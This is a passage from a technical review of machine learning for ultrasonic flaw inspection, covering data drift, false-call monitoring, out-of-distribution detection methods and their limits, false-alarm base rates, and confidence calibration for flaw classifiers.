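*Whose Plane to Take?*, presented by Austin Yunker of Argonne, addresses the problem with a collection of models, each trained on a different fuselage. The model trained on the most recent fuselage did not always give the best results on a new one. If the data had drifted steadily in one direction, the newest model should usually have performed best, so differences between individual fuselages may matter more than the time between them. A company that simply retrains every few months could end up with a worse model for the next aircraft.

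Spirit's scans take up so much space that staff routinely move old ones to tape, so they can't be compared directly with new data. The researchers instead chose a model by how accurately it could reconstruct the new scans, a method related to the detectors in the next section. For simpler batch tests, a company could save a histogram of each measurement before archiving the scans. A hundred numbers are enough for an approximate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, far fewer than the roughly 214 million in the fuselage scan in *DOC-DICAM*.

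Factory use may provide better evidence. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne AI tools power safer, faster aerospace inspections*, Spirit is introducing the group's tool for all ultrasonic inspections of the forward fuselage on one commercial aircraft programme. In early use, the tool cut inspection time by 7%. The team checked its accuracy against scans that experts had already reviewed. Repeating that comparison periodically would show whether the model was getting worse.

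### Is a rising false call rate an early warning?

ENIQ recommends close monitoring of false calls. This is practical because analysts can count false calls during their normal review of the regions a model flags, whereas they can't count missed flaws that way. ENIQ expects false calls to rise before misses do, because there are more chances to make a false call.

Sun and colleagues' results can test this reasoning. They took the network trained on plate A and ran it on three other specimens, first with matching data and then with one thing changed. Each cell gives the share of flaw images recognised, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

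| Test condition | Specimen B | Specimen C | Specimen D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probe and pre-processing | 83% / 5% | 31% / 8% | 89% / 14% |
| Gain not adjusted | 28% / 0% | 15% / 0% | 94% / 14% |
| Images not cropped | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 40% / 8% |
| Longitudinal probe | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Detection got worse in eight of the nine changed tests, and the false call rate fell in all eight.

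This is because both rates depend on the same threshold. The model flags any image that scores high enough, whether or not it contains a flaw. A change that weakens the pattern the network responds to lowers the scores of flawed and clean images together, so the model flags fewer of both. ENIQ's argument holds when unfamiliar data raise scores or shift them in both directions.

A network trained on the mixed-metal specimen F recognised only 3% of the flaw images in plate A and wrongly flagged 39% of the clean ones, so the alarm would have been justified. In other cases the model made many more false calls but missed almost no flaws. The network trained at 60 degrees was useless as a filter at 45 degrees because it flagged most clean images, but it also flagged 99% of the flaw images.

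An obvious improvement is to investigate falls as well as rises. If a model normally flags a share p of clean images, the chance of no false calls in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 5% rate and 100 images, that is about 0.6%, so silence would be suspicious. (Neighbouring B-scans again provide less evidence than their number implies.)

A rule based on the false call rate fails for a model that rarely makes false calls. The network in Elen and colleagues' slides made none on specimen D, where it worked well, or on specimen C, where it missed every flaw image, so its false call rate could not have revealed the failure.

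A false call monitor is useful, but it may not reveal that a model has begun to miss flaws. A more direct test is to run the model regularly on a specimen with known flaws, scanned with the equipment in use that day. This would have immediately exposed the failure of Sun and colleagues' network when the beam angle changed from 45 to 60 degrees. The test would not detect a loss of contact later in the shift, or a weld that differs from the specimen.

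### Where to set the limits

Rules on individual measurements miss unfamiliar combinations. Suppose the training data contain 30 mm plates scanned at 45 degrees and 70 mm plates scanned at 60 degrees. A 70 mm plate scanned at 45 degrees passes both the thickness check and the angle check, although the model was never trained on that combination. The rules also miss any difference that nobody thought to measure. Finally, a scan that is valid in every respect can contain a flaw that is hard to see, like the saw cut inside the weld of plate B.

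Tightening the limits catches more bad scans but also rejects more good ones. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly rejects 1% of good scans, together they reject 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A limit of three standard deviations on a single, normally distributed measurement would reject around 1,100 of the 417,960 A-scans in the *DOC-DICAM* fuselage scan even if all of them were good. In a nuclear plant, a repeat scan can lengthen an outage and expose the inspectors to more radiation. Operators may also learn to override the check if it rejects too many good scans.

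The edge of the training data is therefore a poor default limit. Skipping the gain adjustment did no harm on specimen D but a great deal on specimen B. Before the model goes into use, developers can change the gain, angle or cropping in small steps on several specimens with known flaws. They can then set each limit where detection starts to get worse on the most sensitive specimen.

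## How can a system recognise data unlike its training data?

Rules on individual measurements miss unfamiliar combinations, such as a thick plate scanned at an angle that the training data includes only for thin plates. Another approach is to compute a single number that measures how much a whole scan differs from the training data. Machine learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and an out-of-distribution input is one that differs in kind from the training data.

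*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, reduces the method to a score s(x) and a threshold λ. If s(x) is at or above λ, the software treats the input x as foreign. Otherwise it passes x to the model. Developers often set λ from valid data alone. For example, they might score 1,000 valid scans that they kept out of training, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set λ to the 950th. The detector will then reject about 5% of valid scans. This procedure doesn't measure how many bad scans the detector will catch, because it uses only valid scans.

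Researchers mostly report two figures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random foreign input gets a higher score than a random valid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The FPR@95 is the share of foreign inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of valid ones, so lower is better.

### Scores from the classifier's output

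The cheapest score uses the classifier's own confidence:

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the softmax value for class k. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the score is the same for raw scores of 1 and −1 as for −9 and −11.

The energy score works on the raw scores fₖ directly:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

For raw scores of 1 and −1 the energy is −1.13, and for −9 and −11 it is 8.87, so the energy reflects the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. But the energy can be misleading. In the earlier gain example, the scan recorded 20 dB too high has raw scores of 10 and −10 and an energy of −10, so it looks more familiar than the correct scan.

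### Distances between features

Other scores look one layer further back, at the features, the list of numbers h that the network computes just before its final layer. For the Mahalanobis distance, developers run the training data through the network and record the average features μ_c of each class c, together with a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

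s(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A small example shows why the covariance matters. In place of learned features, take the height of the back-wall echo and the level of grain noise, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Higher gain or better contact raises both, so suppose their correlation is 0.95. For a scan with values a and b, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 1.9ab + b²) / (1 − 0.95²)

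A scan at (2, 2) has d² = 0.4/0.0975 = 4.1, a distance of 2.0. A scan at (2, −2), with a strong back-wall echo and hardly any grain noise, has d² = 15.6/0.0975 = 160, a distance of 12.6. If the measurements are normally distributed, about 13% of valid scans lie further out than the first scan, and practically none lie as far out as the second. Separate limits of three standard deviations on each measurement would pass both scans, because they cannot detect an unusual combination of measurements.

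The Mahalanobis distance can be misleading when the training data do not form a single cloud around each average. In the earlier example, half the training scans are of 30 mm plates at 45 degrees and half are of 70 mm plates at 60 degrees. If the developers fit one average to all of them, a 50 mm plate scanned at 52.5 degrees has a distance of zero, although no training scan resembles it.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this. The software stores the features of the training scans and measures how far the new scan lies from the kth closest of them:

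s(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

The 50 mm plate is now far from all the training data. The drawback is that valid scans from a sparsely sampled part of the domain also appear unlike the training data.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a separate network with two halves. The encoder compresses a scan into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the scan from that list. Developers train it on valid scans, so it should rebuild similar scans well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n values of the original and the rebuilt version x̂:

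s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

*Trimming the Risk* (2024) uses a variational autoencoder to filter out images that fall outside the domain of a visual inspection system. This type of model compresses each image into a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. The method needs no flaw labels and does not depend on the classifier.

Reconstruction error also depends on how complicated the scan is. An autoencoder may reproduce a blank scan with very low error because there is almost nothing to rebuild, so the simple rules for missing data are still necessary.

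### Very foreign and slightly foreign inputs

Detection can work very well when the data differ clearly from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for 2D XRD Interpretation Using Simulated and Experimental Data* (2026) describes a test on X-ray diffraction, which identifies a material's crystal structure from the way it scatters X-rays. The models were trained to recognise three crystal structures, then tested on pure noise and on patterns from silicon carbide, which has none of the three. An ordinary convolutional network accepted all of these inputs at the chosen threshold. A modified network accepted none, with an AUROC of 0.998 for noise and 0.997 for silicon carbide.

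The results are much worse for inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 photographs from the test material of ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 classes, that belong to none of those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original labellers had called an electric ray. The researchers paired eight classifiers with 21 detectors. Even the best pair, which used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 64.4% of these photographs at the threshold that kept 95% of the valid ones. They also tried models that match images to text, and no combination accepted less than 51% of the unfamiliar photographs.

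Both kinds of unfamiliar input occur in inspection. A disconnected probe produces data like the noise test, while a weld with slightly coarser grains than those in training is closer to the barb. Good results on blank scans and noise are therefore weak evidence that a detector will recognise new welds as unfamiliar.

### Feature collapse

One reason for the poor results is feature collapse, in which the network maps distinct inputs to the same features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs almost completely overlapped those of the cats, because nothing in training had rewarded the network for telling the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

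The same applies to a flaw classifier. If one bright spot near the bottom of the image is enough to separate "flaw" from "non-flaw" in the training data, the network can ignore everything else. A sound weld, a blank scan and an uncropped image might then all produce the same features because none of them has the bright spot. If so, no distance computed from those features can separate them.

The modified network in the diffraction test addresses this problem with SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze the distance between two inputs, so different inputs should keep different features. The last layer then gives a higher uncertainty the further the features lie from those of the training data. This helps with differences that are present in the input array, but it cannot restore information that pre-processing has removed,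 such as the thickness of the plate.

Even without collapse, the detector sometimes misses a difference that the features contain. Li and colleagues measured this by training a simple classifier on the features of both valid and foreign images, which isn't possible for a real detector because its developers don't have the foreign images. They also found that keeping only the most relevant directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign data set made detection worse on others, so developers can't pick them in advance.

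Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same gap with a detector that switches off parts of a network and measures how the output changes. A classifier that had seen the foreign data separated it from valid data with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00 in 19 test settings, and detectors fitted only on valid data never matched it. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, shows both kinds of failure. In two of its five tasks, the features held some signal that the detectors missed. In the other three, even a classifier trained on the correct labels scored around 0.5, so a better detection formula would not have helped.

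The network's training method also affects detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. As the versions became more accurate on their normal task, average detection first improved and then got worse. A company that retrains its flaw model to improve accuracy should therefore test the detector again, even if the detector's code has not changed.

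### Models of the valid data

Software can check inputs with a generative model of the valid data instead of the classifier, which discards information. The generative model estimates p(x), the probability density of an input under the training distribution, and the software rejects inputs with a low density. This check can miss foreign data, because in practice such models sometimes assign it a higher density than their own training data.

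A scan can have a high probability density and still be unlike typical valid scans. Suppose valid scans were pure noise, made of 80,000 independent values drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The array with the highest density is all zeros, which is a blank scan. But the length of a typical scan (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is close to √80,000, or about 283, so almost no valid scan is close to blank.

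Li and colleagues illustrate a second difficulty with a one-dimensional example. Valid values have an average of 0 and foreign values an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the valid data ranks values by their distance from 0, so it treats −2 as being as suspicious as 2, although foreign values almost never occur near −2. This gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while the cruder rule of treating larger values as more foreign gives 0.92. Choosing the better rule requires knowing which side the foreign data lie on, and the valid data don't contain that information.

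### What the proofs rule out

Theorists have asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect foreign data from valid examples alone. They call the problem learnable if an algorithm, given enough valid examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate for every pair of valid and foreign distributions under consideration. If the two distributions overlap, so that the same array can be valid or foreign, some errors are unavoidable.

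Detection may not be learnable even when valid and unfamiliar data do not overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in one such setting, detection is learnable only if the algorithm can choose from practically every conceivable rule. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a lack of overlap does not in general make detection learnable, whatever rules the algorithm can choose from. Any finite set of valid examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries, and the examples alone do not determine which one is right.

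They also proved that detection is possible under extra assumptions. If every foreign input lies more than a known distance τ from all possible valid ones, a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer valid ones as training data accumulate. If the valid data also fit inside a region of limited size, a sufficient number of examples can be calculated in advance, although for an array of 80,000 values it could be impractically large. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have properties like these.

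Some inspection faults probably leave a clear gap between faulty and normal data. For example, a scan with every value at zero is far from any real scan. Loss of contact often leaves no such gap, because the liquid under the probe can thin out gradually, and the echoes fade with it. Someone then has to decide how much fading is acceptable.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a trained classifier are fundamentally misconceived because they do not determine whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are, and confidence scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label.

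A classifier can be unsure about valid data. Some ImageNet photographs, for example, contain objects of several classes, so more than one label is right. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to separate these photographs from foreign ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The opposite error also occurred, as the classifier was just as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about valid images. In inspection, a scan with a faint flaw echo would be like the multi-class photographs, because it is valid but the model ought to be unsure about it.

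The usual fixes also fall short. Disagreement between several models also measures uncertainty about the label, and it shrinks as valid training data grow. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of foreign images improved its detection of most foreign test sets, but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on valid images with noise or similar changes. That loss would outweigh the gain for an inspection company, which wants its model to cope with slightly noisy scans.

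Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should aim to reject wrong predictions rather than foreign data as such. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. Sun and colleagues' ultrasonic results support them. Sun's network did well on pipe D, which contained a type of flaw it had never seen, but missed almost half the images of the saw cut inside the weld of plate B, where the input matched the training data. A perfect detector of foreign data might have rejected correct predictions on the pipe and accepted the misses on the plate.

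Later work on safety monitoring has adopted this aim. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats foreign-data detection as at best a rough proxy for this goal. Detecting foreign data still matters in a regulated industry, because a qualification covers only the stated domain and a result from outside it has no formal support, even if it is right.

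Another approach is to use one score to reject foreign data and a different score to flag uncertain cases. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) recommends a generative score for the first task and softmax confidence for the second. In its tests on recordings of brain activity, the classifier's performance fell almost to chance on foreign recordings. Softmax confidence hardly separated these from valid recordings, while the generative score separated them well. Generative models have failed at this on photographs, so an inspection team would have to check whether the approach works on its own signals.

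For aircraft landing systems, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the model's internal features. Developers first identify which features the prediction relies on, and a monitor then discards the prediction if those features are absent. This could catch a confident but unsupported prediction from an image that looks normal. A "non-flaw" label would be awkward to check this way because it may depend on a feature being absent.

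Some of the pessimism may also come from faulty tests. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on a set of scanned documents. The office memos used as the foreign class had also been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A team could easily repeat this mistake in NDE, for example by holding out one weld as "foreign" after using neighbouring scans from it to fit the detector.

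Li and colleagues concede that training the classifier with an extra class for foreign input does address the right question, but it works only if the foreign examples in training resemble those met later. In their test, a class made of cups and skyscrapers caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. They consider this a severe limit because nobody can foresee everything a self-driving car will meet. Inspection is a more favourable case because a team can deliberately lift the probe off the metal, enter the wrong angle, skip the cropping step or unplug the cable, and collect thousands of examples of each fault. A classifier trained on those examples should recognise the same faults in service, so general detectors would be needed only for faults that nobody foresaw.

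### Large pre-trained models

Training a network on an enormous collection of images gives it more varied features, which reduces collapse but does not eliminate it. Li and colleagues tested a version of DINOv2, a large vision model trained on internet-scale data, with ImageNet as the valid data. On a difficult foreign set, even a classifier trained on the features of both valid and foreign images had an AUROC below 0.95, because some foreign images had features indistinguishable from those of valid ones. The actual detectors did worse, and much of their extra error came from irrelevant features.

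Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to place an image and its description close together, which allows a different kind of check. The developers write one list of names for valid classes and another for things that should not occur. For each name with text features t, the model computes a(x, t) = exp(h·t/τ), where h·t is the similarity between image and text and τ, now a scaling constant, is usually 0.01. The score is the share of the total that falls on the valid names:

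s(x) = Σ a(x, valid) / [Σ a(x, valid) + Σ a(x, invalid)]

A low score marks the input as foreign. With one name on each list and similarities of 0.30 and 0.29, the score is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, so a tiny difference in similarity has a large effect. An inspector could in principle add "ultrasonic scan with lost contact" to the second list, but this would work only if the model had been trained on enough labelled ultrasonic scans to connect those words with the right image.

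*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses a large model that outlines objects on request to check a detector's output. If the detector reports a bottle, the software prompts the large model to find a bottle in the picture, and treats the object as foreign if the large model finds none there. This also removes some of the detector's plain mistakes, such as objects reported where there is nothing, so the method partly serves the aim that Guérin and colleagues proposed.

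Results in industrial inspection are mixed. *AnomalyVFM* (2026) adapts large vision models to detect unusual regions without needing images of the product being inspected, and it beat earlier methods of this type by 3.3 percentage points across nine industrial benchmarks. But in *Seeing the Unseen* (2025), a detector based on CLIP assigned only 47% of 110 wind turbine blade images to the correct one of four categories. It labelled far too many images as structural damage and identified no cases of environmental damage correctly. Ultrasonic B-scans, unlike images of turbine blades, don't look like the photographs these models learned from, so there is little reason to expect better results on them without further training.

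### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 scans are invalid, and that a detector catches 95% of invalid scans and raises a false alarm on 5% of valid ones. It catches 9.5 bad scans on average. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990, which is 499.5. The share of alarms that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 499.5) = 1.9%

This would be an excellent detector by the standards of the tests above, but more than 98 of every 100 alarms would be false. Analysts who find nothing wrong in 50 flagged scans in a row may stop looking carefully at the next one.

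Detecting more of the bad scans would hardly help, since catching all ten would raise the share of alarms that are real to just under 2%. The false alarm rate has to come down. At a rate of 1%, about 9% of alarms would be real, and at 0.1%, about half would be. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need to test about 3,000 independent valid scans without a single false alarm.

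Bad scans tend to come in runs, because a loose cable or a dry patch usually affects many positions. The software could therefore raise an alarm only after three flagged scans in a row. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row at a given position would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. They aren't independent, so the rule reduces false alarms by less than this. It would also miss a fault that spoils a single scan.

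The 95% in this example is also more of a guess than the 5%. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that developers can measure a detector's false alarm rate but not its absolute detection rate, because nobody has a representative sample of all possible foreign data. *Self and domain awareness for machine learning in NDE and SHM* illustrates this problem with simulated corrosion data. The researchers used foreign data they had held back to choose, by eye, a rejection threshold of 0.1 mm for the spread of an ensemble's predictions. They note that in practice a developer would train on all the available data and have no foreign data left for checking the threshold.

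### When the unusual signal is the flaw

In inspection, an unusual input may be the flaw that inspectors are looking for, rather than a nuisance as in most uses of these detectors. Flaws are rare, so a scan of a crack is unlike most of the data. Tunukovic et al. (2024) rely on this in *Unsupervised machine learning for flaw detection in automated ultrasonic testing*, where they use an autoencoder as the flaw detector. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer do the same for welds in *Anomaly Detection of Weld Flaws Using Ultrasonic B-scan Images and Autoencoder*. *RADIOlogy* (2026), on finding defects in images with a vision-language model, calls the defects "out-of-distribution".

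One system can treat a high reconstruction error as a sign of a crack, while another treats it as a reason to ignore the scan. If a company puts an autoencoder in front of its flaw classifier and discards scans whose error is too high, it may discard the most dangerous flaws, because a large or unusual crack is likely to produce a higher error than a small, ordinary one.

Work at the University of Waterloo on Canadian CANDU reactors shows the difficulty with ultrasonic data. These reactors hold their fuel in up to 480 pressure tubes. A rotating probe scans the inside of each tube in a tight spiral, recording 3,600 A-scans per turn. *Evaluating Diffusion Models for the Automation of Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation Data Analysis* (2024) reports tests on scans of a calibration fixture, a mock tube with notches of known shape that operators scan before each real inspection. The researchers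 wanted to estimate where the normal tube surface lay so they could measure how far a flaw departed from it.

They first trained a variational autoencoder on the A-scans and ranked the scans by reconstruction error. They set aside every scan above a chosen percentile as anomalous and trained a diffusion model on the arrival times of the remaining echoes. A diffusion model learns to produce realistic data by removing noise step by step. The anomalous group deliberately combined faulty or noisy recordings with real changes in the surface. This was acceptable because both would distort the estimate of the normal surface. However, a system that rejected the whole group as invalid scans would also discard real surface changes, including the notches.

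The estimates stayed accurate with the threshold at or below the 97th percentile. Raising it to the 98th let in another one percent of the data, which contained enough extreme values to multiply the main model's average error by between 2.8 and 195 in four training set-ups. The set-ups differed in how much data the researchers hid during training. In places, however, a threshold at the 95th percentile was too strict and set aside data that were probably sound.

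A percentile threshold also rejects a fixed share of the data, whatever their quality. At the 95th percentile, that is 180 A-scans per turn on average. If 10% of the recording is faulty, at least half of the faulty part remains. With a threshold in fixed units, set on earlier valid scans, the number of rejections would vary with the quality of the data, but this approach would depend on the new data resembling the old.

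Inspectors must report any departure of 100 micrometres or more from the normal surface, and experts consider manual measurements accurate to within a 40-micrometre band at best. The Waterloo researchers judge their estimates at least as good as manual analysis, but want further study of departures under 100 micrometres. The evidence comes from a fixture with clean, known notches, so it does not show how the autoencoder would rank real damage in a used tube.

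A related Waterloo thesis, *Towards Decision Support and Automation for Safety Critical Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, reports that an earlier autoencoder method for the same tubes was too sensitive to outliers and had no good mechanism for diagnosing faults. A reconstruction error is a single number, so it can't be used to tell whether the cause was a crack, a bubble or a worn bearing. A mechanical cause is plausible, since *Using Deep Learning to Automate the Detection of Flaws* (2021) mentions that a change to the inspection tool had introduced mechanical chatter into scans of CANDU tubes. A detector fitted to scans from before the change might flag both chatter and flaws.

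More information can often distinguish a crack from a measurement fault. Reconstruction error can be measured at every point of the scan, and its pattern is more useful than its average. A crack usually raises the error in a small area that lines up across neighbouring scans, while a gain error or a loose cable affects most of the image. Chatter should follow the movement of the tool and change with scanning speed, whereas a crack stays at the same place on the tube. Developers can also include known flaws in the detector's training data so that ordinary cracks count as familiar, although a rare type of flaw will still look unfamiliar. A high score should therefore lead to a new scan or review by a human analyst, and the software should never record the area as free of flaws.

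## Why is a confidence score not an error bound, and how can it be calibrated?

A scan can pass every check, resemble the training data closely, and still be hard to read, like the scans of the saw cut inside the weld of plate B. The inspector then needs to know how far to trust each result.

A classifier's confidence score is not an error bound. Softmax gives the score the form of a probability, but it doesn't ensure that predictions scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time. Even if they were, 0.95 would be a rate over many scans, not a limit on the error in any one of them. One call in twenty would still be wrong, and the score would not show which one. The score also applies only to the class. A confidence of 0.95 that a scan shows a crack doesn't indicate whether the reported length is off by 1 mm or 5 mm.

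### One set of weights

Training ends with a single set of weights, although many other sets might have fitted the training data equally well. Those other sets can give different answers on a new scan.

Suppose a team trains a small model to detect flaws from two measurements, the height h of an echo as a percentage of the screen and its width w in millimetres. In the training data, every flaw has a height of 80 and a width of 8, and every clean scan has a height of 20 and a width of 2. One model that fits these data uses only the height, with a raw score of (h − 50)/10. Another uses only the width, with a raw score of w − 5. Both models give every training flaw a raw score of 3, or a confidence of 0.95, and every clean scan a raw score of −3, or a confidence of 0.05, so their training loss is identical. But for a new scan with a tall, narrow echo, with height 80 and width 2, the first model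 gives "flaw" a confidence of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.05.

The team has only one of these models, so it sees one of these numbers and has no sign that an equally good model would have given the opposite answer.

Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the resulting prediction as

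p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the scan, y the class, D the training data and w now stands for the weights. The formula averages the predictions of all possible networks, counting each according to how plausible its weights are given the training data. If the two small models above were the only candidates and equally plausible, the average for the tall, narrow echo would be 0.50. Adding one labelled scan with such an echo to the training data would make one model more plausible and move the average towards its prediction. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it.

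### Noise in the scan and gaps in the training

Noise or ambiguity in the measurement causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data does not remove. Gaps in what the model has learned cause epistemic uncertainty, which suitable data can reduce. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) traces the distinction to engineering risk and reliability analysis, and gives sensor noise and variation between specimens as examples of aleatoric uncertainty.

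Li's 2023 thesis on NDE, *Uncertainty Quantification Framework with Interdependent Dynamics of Data, Modeling, and Learning*, traces uncertainty in the data to the material, the geometry of the flaw and the measurement itself. A flaw also blocks sound from reaching the metal behind it. *On the uncertainty in the segmentation of ultrasound images* (2023) reports that this shadow zone led to high uncertainty when networks outlined flaws. More training images would not recover the missing sound, but a scan from another direction might.

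Sun and colleagues' network probably failed at 60 degrees because of epistemic uncertainty, since only the angle differed from the training data. The uncertainty about the saw cut inside the weld is harder to classify. The cut's echo was weak, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty, but more training examples of flaws inside welds might also have helped.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on how developers set up the model, and Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. For example, resizing removed information about the plate's thickness from Sun and colleagues' images. Any resulting uncertainty is aleatoric for that network, because more resized images would not reduce it. If the developers supplied the thickness as a second input, the network could learn to use it, and the same uncertainty would become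 epistemic.

An ordinary classifier can learn some aleatoric uncertainty. If half the training scans with a certain faint echo contain a flaw, the loss is lowest when the score for that echo is 0.5. But a single softmax score has no separate term for epistemic uncertainty, so the model with the height rule gives the tall, narrow echo 0.95, the same score it gives a familiar one.

### An exception: Gaussian processes

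Some machine learning models produce a variance by construction. The best known is the Gaussian process, which engineers have used since the early 2000s as a cheap substitute for expensive simulations. It predicts a value for a new input from the training examples, giving more influence to those that are similar. A kernel, a formula chosen by the developers, defines the similarity. A common choice is

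k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where σ sets how much the output varies overall and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With one noise-free training example at distance r, the variance of the prediction is σ²(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)). If the output is a crack length and σ is 2 mm, the standard deviation is zero at the training example, 0.94 mm at half of ℓ, and 1.98 mm at twice ℓ. Far from all the training data, the model falls back to its starting assumption and reports the full 2 mm.

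The missing error estimate therefore comes from choosing an ordinary neural network, not from machine learning as such. Gaussian processes are less common on raw scans for two reasons. The first is that they need a lot of memory and computing time, because the standard calculation uses a matrix with one row and one column for each training example. For the 25,625 simulated images that Pyle and colleagues used for crack sizing, the matrix would have about 657 million entries and take up over 5 gigabytes. Doubling the number of images would multiply the computing time by about eight.

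The second reason is that distance between raw images is a poor measure of similarity. If an echo moves down by a few rows, its bright pixels no longer overlap their old positions, and the two images may be as far apart as images of different flaws. A convolutional network copes better with such shifts because its filters slide across the image. Developers can apply a Gaussian process to a few measurements of the echo, or to features that a network has learned, as SNGP does approximately. With learned features, however, the variance is useful only if the network keeps the features of familiar and unfamiliar scans apart.

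A built-in variance can also be wrong. *Statistical methods for resolving poor uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials* (2023) compared uncertainty estimates for models of the forces between atoms. The Gaussian process was systematically underconfident, so its error estimates were too large, even though it looked well calibrated on a simpler plot.

### How to measure calibration

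To check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, a team collects test scans with known answers and sorts the model's calls into bins by confidence, for example from 0.6 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.8. The team then plots the share of correct calls in each bin against the bin's average confidence, which gives a reliability diagram. A well-calibrated model's points follow the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

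The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of calls in bin m, N the total number, accₘ the share of correct calls in the bin and confₘ its average confidence. If 800 of 1,000 calls have a confidence of 0.99 and 95% of them are right, while the other 200 have a confidence of 0.70 and 65% of them are right, then

ECE = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.042

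On average, the confidence differs from the true rate by 4.2 percentage points. The most confident group has an error rate of 5%, five times the 1% its score implies.

The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) uses ten bins of equal width, while other researchers use bins with equal numbers of images.

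Sizing needs a different definition of calibration. Pyle and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning in Ultrasonic Crack Characterization*, count a crack-sizing model as calibrated if its error is in proportion to its stated uncertainty. If the model gives crack lengths with 95% intervals of ±1 mm, about 95% of the true lengths should lie inside them. If only 80% do, a simple correction is to widen every interval by the same factor. For normally distributed errors, the factor is 1.96/1.28, so the intervals become ±1.53 mm. *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology* (2025) tried corrections of this type on surface texture measurements and kept them only if they improved the intervals without making the predictions less accurate.

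### What a good average can hide

Flaws are rare in service, so they contribute little to an average over all calls. Take 1,000 scans, 15 of which contain a flaw. A model labels 990 of them "non-flaw" with a confidence of 0.99, and 980 of these labels are right. It labels the other 10 "flaw" with a confidence of 0.85, and only 5 of these are right. The ECE is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0036

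This is an excellent figure, but only half of the "flaw" calls are correct, well below their stated confidence of 85%. The "non-flaw" calls are almost perfectly calibrated, yet 10 of them are missed flaws, which is two-thirds of all the flaws in the set.

Calculating the error separately for each label would expose the poor "flaw" scores. In a two-class task, a team can also compare the probability of "flaw" for every scan with how often flaws occur, which is the target that *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) uses. Either way, there may be few flaws to count, which would make the estimate imprecise. For example, five correct calls out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

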